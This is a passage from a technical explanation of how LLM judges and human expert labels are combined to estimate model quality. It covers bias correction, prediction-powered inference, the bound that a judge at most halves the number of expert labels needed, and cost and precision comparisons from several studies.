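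The correction also needs a transport assumption, that the judge's error rates stay the same on a new model's answers. This assumption fails if the judge misses more errors in those answers, for example because they are longer or more fluent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

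### How many expert scores a jury saves

In the example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, having people label 200 random outputs and ignoring the judge would have given an interval of ±7 points, narrower than the ±10 with the judge's help. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise than human labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.9, it is more precise if the true share of good outputs is between 17% and 83%, so for a model that is right 95% of the time, human labels alone would be more precise.

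*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this loss of precision when people label a random sample of the new model's own outputs. Like the corrected mean, it adds the average difference between human and judge scores to the judge's average. It also gives the judge's contribution a weight, which shrinks towards zero if the judge is uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate is

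(variance of the expert scores / m) × (1 − r²),

where m is the number of expert scores and r is the correlation between judge and expert. The m scores are therefore as useful as m / (1 − r²) expert scores without a judge. In VALID, r² is roughly 0.45 for diagnosis and 0.25 for safety. For a single model, 100 panel scores combined with the jury would be worth about 180 panel scores on diagnosis and 133 on safety.

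Dorner and colleagues prove that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. Using such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many outputs it scores. The proof covers outputs that are either right or wrong, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives graded scores.

Yes-or-no questions show why. When the judge and the model give different answers, exactly one of them is right. If the model is at least as accurate as the judge, the model is right in at least half of these cases, so at most half of the judge's rejections are correct. Let w be the share of rejections that are correct and d the share of answers that the judge rejects. Even if the judge never passes a wrong answer,

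r² = w(1 − d) / (1 − wd),

which is never more than w, and w is at most one half. The saving is usually smaller. If the judge and the model are both right 90% of the time and err independently, r² is 0.39, and 100 human labels are worth 164. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when one of the best models judged much weaker ones.

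The bound does not strictly apply to VALID, because a judge with a reference answer can be more accurate than the model it grades. Even so, the jury's correlations with the panels imply that its savings are below one half.

Using judges saved almost no human ratings in Lyu and Thompson's audit of workplace tasks. They estimated the workers' mean rating and the share of acceptable responses from human ratings for 5% to 50% of the tasks, with and without the judges' scores. Using some of these ratings to fit an isotonic curve left the typical error about the same as with human ratings alone and made the intervals 2% to 12% wider. Adding raw judge scores with a tuned weight changed the error by −4% to +2%. Giving the raw scores full weight increased it by up to 80%.

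The judges' calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so a linear correction could reduce the standard error by only 1 − √(1 − 0.085), or 4.3%, at most. Collecting about 9% more human ratings would have the same effect. Some of the unexplained variance is probably random variation between workers, which no judge can predict.

Landesberg and Narayan report much larger savings. Their method used GPT-5 scores for 5% of one system's answers, which is 1% of all the answers. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring every answer with GPT-5, and put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order. This is consistent with the bound because the two options are not equally precise. Scoring every answer would measure each system's average far more precisely than needed to rank five systems, one of them deliberately bad.

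Using one curve for all five systems also lowered the cost. A jury can save the most expert time when its curve is reused, but reuse depends on transport. Suppose researchers want a standard error of 0.1 points on VALID's diagnosis scale for each of ten models. Without a jury, they would need about 180 panel scores per model, or 1,800 in all. With a jury and a separate correction for each model, they would need about 1,000 in all. One shared curve fitted on 330 scores would achieve roughly the same precision if transport held for all ten models. Testing transport with 50 panel scores per model would bring the total to 830, and the tests could still miss shifts smaller than about 0.3 points.
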